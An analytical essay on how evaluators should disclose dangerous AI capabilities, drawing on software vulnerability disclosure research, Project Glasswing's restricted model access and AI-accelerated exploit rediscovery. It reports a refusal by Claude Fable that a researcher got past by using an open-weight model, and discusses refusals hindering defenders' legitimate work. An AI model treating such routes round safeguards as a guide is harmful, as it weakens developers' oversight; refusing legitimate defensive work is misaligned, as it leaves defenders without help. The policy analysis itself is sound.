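Evaluators who have estimated when a capability will become dangerous still have to decide whom to tell and how much to reveal. Their decision can change the estimate, because publishing a demonstration may help attackers repeat it as well as help defenders prepare. Security researchers have argued about the same problem with software flaws since the 1990s, and they have some evidence about what attackers do after a flaw is published.

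### Full disclosure, secrecy and deadlines

Under full disclosure, whoever finds a flaw publishes it at once, whether or not a patch exists. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* traces the practice to the 1990s, when researchers grew tired of waiting for software makers to fix the flaws they reported. Supporters argue that users who know about a flaw can protect themselves, and that public pressure makes companies write patches faster. An earlier study that Ozment summarises did find that companies patched sooner after immediate publication and were more likely to patch at all. But the study noted that immediate publication increases attacks, and many users can do little to protect themselves until a patch arrives.

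Supporters of secrecy sometimes object to more than early publication. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper from 2004, argued that a researcher who finds a flaw may do less harm by telling nobody, not even the software's maker, because the patch also shows attackers that the flaw exists. Rescorla compares the costs of two choices:

- If the researcher reports the flaw, attackers learn about it when the patch comes out and do damage D to people who haven't installed the patch.
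- If the researcher stays silent, attackers find the flaw themselves with probability p. They then do damage S in secret, and damage D once the flaw becomes public.

Reporting is better only if p × (S + D) is greater than D. This means p must be above 91% if secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as public ones, and above 50% if they do equal damage.

Rescorla thought there was a low probability that someone else would find the same flaw. Records of flaws found between 1997 and 2002 showed little sign that years of searching had left fewer to find. On the most favourable reading, researchers took about two and a half years to find half of a program's flaws, but the data were also consistent with an almost endless supply. If the supply is that large and people find flaws in random order, two people will seldom find the same one.

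Rescorla added that delay has some value even if attackers eventually find every flaw, because most people would rather suffer a loss later than now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting reduces harm only if flaws that attackers find first do at least 12% more damage than flaws that researchers find first. Rescorla doubted that they do, partly because secret attacks were thought to be discovered within about a month. But the zero-days that Bilge and Dumitraş later studied had been in use for an average of 312 days before disclosure, which weakens this argument.

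Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise in which the software's maker hears about a flaw first but can't delay publication indefinitely. CERT/CC set a 45-day deadline in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, and waits another 30 days before publishing details if a patch arrives in time. In one theoretical model that Ozment describes, neither immediate publication nor secrecy is best, and the ideal deadline is shorter than software makers would choose. In another, the ideal deadline depends on how dangerous the flaw is, how hard it is to patch and what kind of people use the software. A fixed deadline is easier to enforce, but it will be too short for some flaws and too long for others. It also keeps users uninformed while they wait, which is a serious drawback if attackers already know about the flaw.

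### How often two people find the same flaw

Much of this dispute is about p. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Leichter, 2004), a mailing-list message named after Rescorla's paper, quotes an early exchange about it. Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, people tended to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the question had not been studied enough.

Ozment studied how often people independently find the same flaw a year later, using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 flaws. For 14 of them, or 7.7%, Ozment could confirm from the finders' own reports or by email that at least two people had found the flaw independently. In one case, the second report arrived nine days after the first.

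The true share is probably higher. Microsoft may not have credited every finder, anyone who found a flaw after the patch came out had no reason to report it, and attackers don't report flaws at all. But most of Ozment's finders wanted credit, and attackers may search in different places.

A 7.7% chance of rediscovery doesn't by itself refute Rescorla, because at that rate reporting a flaw reduces harm only if secret attacks do more than 12 times as much damage as public ones. But most of Ozment's cases cover only the few months that Microsoft needed to write a patch, and a flaw that nobody reports can go unpatched for years. If the chance of rediscovery were 7.7% in every three-month period, it would reach 27% in a year and 62% in three years. At 62%, reporting would reduce harm if secret attacks did more than about 60% as much damage as public ones. Rescorla's case for silence is therefore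 much weaker for software that stays in use for a long time.

AI is likely to increase the chance that different people independently find the same flaw. Ozment's first explanation for such rediscovery is that people use similar tools, and two people who run the same model on the same program are using nearly identical ones. No study has yet measured how much more often they find the same flaw as a result.

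### What attackers do after publication

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured attacks on 14 decoy computers during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They followed 328 flaws, some secret at the time, some public without a patch, and some already patched. They analysed the data in several ways. Two of the analyses give these changes in the number of attacks per computer per day:

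| Event | Comparing changes in averages | Regression with controls for each flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a secret flaw without a patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| The maker patches a flaw that is already public | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| The maker patches a secret flaw | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Both analyses suggest that publication leads to more attacks, and that a patch for a secret flaw also alerts attackers. Their results differ for patches for flaws that are already public. When Arora and colleagues also allowed for the time since publication and patching, they found that such patches greatly reduced attacks. That result evidently depends on the method, and only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks.

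Attacks on flaws published with a patch began an average of 16 days after publication, compared with 40 days for flaws published without one. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers learn from patches. The two groups of flaws may also have differed in other ways, such as how easy they were to attack.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) uses 2.4 billion alerts from security systems at 960 firms to compare flaws published immediately with flaws first reported privately. Immediate publication led to earlier first attacks and spread attacks to more firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same. In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra explain that attacks on immediately published flaws also ended sooner, probably because firms put protections in place faster. They don't conclude that private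 reporting is always better.

For an evaluator, the timing of attacks may matter more than their total over the year. An attack that comes two weeks earlier may reach a hospital before its staff have installed a patch. Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when researchers were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked defenders. If this still holds, immediate publication was riskier than usual in 2026, when the number of flaws disclosed each month doubled between January and August.

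### Project Glasswing

The closest test of these ideas for an AI capability began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected organisations, which could use it to find flaws in their own software and in open-source programs. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that it did not name, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

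Anthropic combined this restricted access with coordinated disclosure. In its first update, it described the industry convention as publishing 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from its models throughout. Mosk measured how each group's disclosures changed from the six months before the launch to the six months after it. The difference between the two changes estimates the effect of access, assuming disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups. A second comparison used 26 large firms from outside China that were not members at the launch. It stops in May because some of them may have gained access in June.

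| Change at Glasswing firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | up about 120% | up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | down 0.9 points from 1.4% | no significant change |
| Share exploited within three months | no significant change | down 1.2 points from 1.9% |

Much of the gap between 120% and 40% may come from timing. Even compared with Chinese firms, disclosures were only about 27% higher in the first month of access and 68% higher in the second, and most of the larger increases came later. The comparison that produced the 40% figure covers only those early months. That figure is also less certain, and by one of Mosk's two tests it is not significant at the usual 5% level.

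The fall in the share of flaws exploited doesn't necessarily mean that attacks fell, because the share also drops when firms disclose more flaws. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 377 flaws a month, and attackers exploited six or seven of those, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms had disclosed 845 a month and attackers had still exploited six or seven, the share would have fallen to 0.8%. Mosk found this kind of dilution, with no significant change in the number of exploited flaws compared with the non-Chinese firms, although the data can rule out only a doubling, not a moderate rise or fall. Mosk calls the decline in the share "suggestive rather than established".

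The results are still good news about disclosure. The firms published hundreds of additional flaws a month, and there is no sign that attackers exploited them. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the lack of exploitation can't be explained by the flaws being trivial. The firms may also have found flaws that attackers would have used later. If so, the number of zero-days should eventually fall, but it had not by the end of the study. Many of the zero-days attackers used in those months probably dated from before the launch.

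The Chinese firms are a useful comparison group because none of them could get the model, but they differ from the Glasswing firms in several ways. Two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, accounted for about 43% of the Chinese firms' disclosed flaws. Chinese law requires firms to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what people can tell organisations abroad. Mosk found no sign that these rules or their enforcement had changed around the launch, and a test with a pretend launch a year earlier found no effect. Slow detection is the main problem for the exploitation results. The first evidence of an attack on a Chinese firm's flaw typically appeared 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing firms. Only eight Chinese flaws in the sample had recorded exploitation within three months.

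Anthropic also chose the firms, all of which are large and American, so smaller organisations might not benefit as much. The average Glasswing firm went from publishing about 4 internally found flaws a month to publishing 32. It seems to have fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, but Mosk could measure this only for flaws that became public. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, while the study implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month, so most of the flaws were still awaiting a fix or publication.

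Firms without access to Mythos Preview may have benefited indirectly. Outside researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software before the launch reported 57% fewer flaws there afterward and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' software. They seem to have moved to programs where they didn't have to compete with Mythos Preview.

Mosk's study measures the value of early access to Mythos Preview for the firms that received it. Both of its comparisons are between those firms and firms without early access, so neither shows what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone, including attackers. The study therefore can't settle whether Anthropic was right to restrict the model.

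The head start in writing exploits had not ended by June, although some people thought it had. SecureWorld's *Alert* argued that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 undercut the restriction because it had matched Mythos at finding bugs. On ExploitBench, however, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 and Mythos Preview at 57.2. GLM-5.3 challenged the restriction much more strongly, but its weights came out only at the end of August.

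### When there is no patch to wait for

Coordinated disclosure works because a software maker can write one patch and send it to everybody. In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that AI researchers shouldn't simply copy this practice. Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends on whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders have a fix they can spread quickly. Many harmful uses of AI exploit weaknesses in people and institutions, which are slow to change. Publishing a better way to clone voices, for example, would help fraudsters long before every company had changed its payment rules.

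This is a good argument against publishing methods but a weaker one against warnings, because a company can't change its payment rules in response to a danger it hasn't heard of. An AI demonstration usually contains several kinds of information, which evaluators can release separately. In the Firefox case, Anthropic could tell Mozilla about each flaw privately and publish the success rate and cost without publishing working exploits for unpatched flaws. Knowing that an exploit costs $2,000 helps defenders plan for it, even though it also shows attackers, mainly, that the attempt is worth making.

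Developers have also tried releasing models in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. In August of that year, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version, two recent graduates released their own model of the same size. A staged release therefore delays access only until somebody else reproduces the work.

A two-week delay, like Z.ai's before it released the weights of GLM-5.3, leaves time for two weekly browser updates but is too short for most software. Before Project Glasswing, its member firms fixed within 90 days only 28% of the flaws reported to them by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes on researchers' findings. A staged release is most useful if defenders have specific work to do between stages and can finish it.

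### When a hint is enough

An embargo is an agreed period of secrecy in which maintainers prepare a fix. It assumes that outsiders who know only that a flaw exists, or roughly where it is, will need a long time to find it. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, argued that this assumption no longer holds. Maintainers had shared a proposed fix for discussion, which normally takes a few days, and within about ten minutes his website was receiving probes for that kind of flaw, according to a blog post about his argument (Willison, 2026).

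Websites receive automated probes all the time, so the timing could have been a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's own experiment is better evidence. Madhavapeddy reports finding the exploit with AI agents "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). An expert maintainer may give an agent better directions than a typical attacker would, but attackers can make many attempts.

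If AI makes rediscovery faster, long embargoes become less safe. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each week of finding an embargoed flaw. Over a 13-week embargo, the attacker has about a 23% chance of finding it. If hints and better models raise the weekly chance to 10%, the 13-week chance rises to about 75%. Cutting the embargo to two weeks would reduce the total chance to 19%, but most maintainers can't prepare and distribute a fix that quickly.

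The growing number of security reports slows responses further. Willison reports that the maintainer of the file-copying program rclone received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. The wait for a CVE number from GitHub had grown from two or three days to three or four weeks. Wiz Research used AI models to find a serious flaw in PHP, the language behind many websites, and reported it on 24 August. In the planned timeline that Willison reproduces, PHP's developers acknowledge the report on 21 September and release a patch on 21 October. Anyone using similar models might have found the same flaw in the eight weeks before the patch.

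Even a notice that an embargo exists may now reveal too much. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. This was meant to help other companies prepare to pass on the patch. Such a notice reveals less than a proposed fix does, but an attacker can use it to choose which product to search with an AI agent.

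According to a summary by a reader of Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy's proposals include developing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously, and having network companies block attacks before users install a patch. Developing fixes in private reduces the public review that open-source projects rely on. Continuous updates shorten the patch gap but leave less time for testing, and a faulty update can stop computers from working.

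### Matching the response to the estimate

An evaluator can usually combine several responses, and each carries a different cost if the estimate is wrong.

| Response | When it fits | Cost if misuse comes sooner than expected | Cost if it comes later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | a particular flaw or organisation is at risk | people outside the group are unprepared | recipients spend time on a false alarm |
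| Delayed detail | defenders can finish a fix before attackers catch up | users don't know they need protection | other researchers can't check or build on the work |
| Restricted access | no comparable model is available to attackers | defenders left out of the group face attacks without the model | legitimate users lose months of use |
| Stronger safeguards | attackers would mainly use the developer's own service | attackers have already done damage or moved to another model | the model refuses legitimate work |
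| Public alert | misuse is likely soon and the public can act | people have too little time to respond | people take the next alert less seriously |

When an estimate covers several years, the least disruptive responses should come first. The March 2026 evidence about Firefox supported dates from May 2026 to June 2029 for a real-world threat. Private warnings to Mozilla made sense for any date in that range, because its developers could fix the flaws regardless of when attackers would arrive. A more disruptive step, such as restricting a model, can wait for evidence that the danger is close, but only if the evaluator decides in advance what evidence would count. Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits would have met almost any such condition. Releasing weights or a working exploit is irreversible, so a wide estimate is a reason to delay it.

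Private warnings can take up much of the recipient's time, even when they take the sender little. In April, Willison quoted Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, as spending "hours per day" on security reports, many of them very good. About three-quarters of rclone's reports contained something worth attention. If each report takes two hours to check, 40 reports a month would take the maintainer 80 hours, about 20 of them spent on false alarms. Evaluators can reduce this work by checking their findings first and sending a proposed patch, as Anthropic did with Firefox.

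An evaluator who withholds details should set a date for publishing them. If maintainers need three months to fix a flaw and attackers will probably need six to exploit it, withholding the exploit for three months does little harm. If attackers will probably need only one month, users should at least hear about the danger and how to reduce it before the fix is ready. The evaluator can still keep the exploit private, although Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that even a general warning will help some attackers.

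Restricted access makes the choice of members very important, because large firms already have security teams, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have none. Madhavapeddy publicly asked for Glasswing access for the OCaml team. Members can also lose access suddenly. SecureWorld reports that a later model, Mythos 5, was unavailable for about two weeks in June, until the US government allowed Anthropic to restore it to roughly 100 vetted American organisations. An organisation that depends on a restricted model for defence should have another way to do the same work.

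The value of safeguards depends on what else attackers can use. Claude Fable refused to help Madhavapeddy look for the OCaml exploit, so he used the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro instead. An attacker could have done the same, so a safeguard like this delays a careful defender without stopping anyone. It is much more useful while no comparable open-weight model exists. Developers can therefore use the time open-weight models take to catch up to estimate roughly when to reconsider which requests to block. In the meantime, verified access reduces how much refusals hinder defenders, but volunteers may find it harder to qualify than companies do.

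Public alerts produce false alarms even when the forecasts are good. If an agency issues alerts when the chance of serious attacks is about 20%, about four in five alerts will be followed by no serious attacks. This can still be the right policy if the precautions take little money or effort. But if the agency says "attacks are coming" each time, it will seem wrong most of the time, and people may ignore the alert that matters. It would do better to publish the probability, the period it covers and the recommended precautions. Readers could then check, over many alerts, whether serious attacks follow about one in five.
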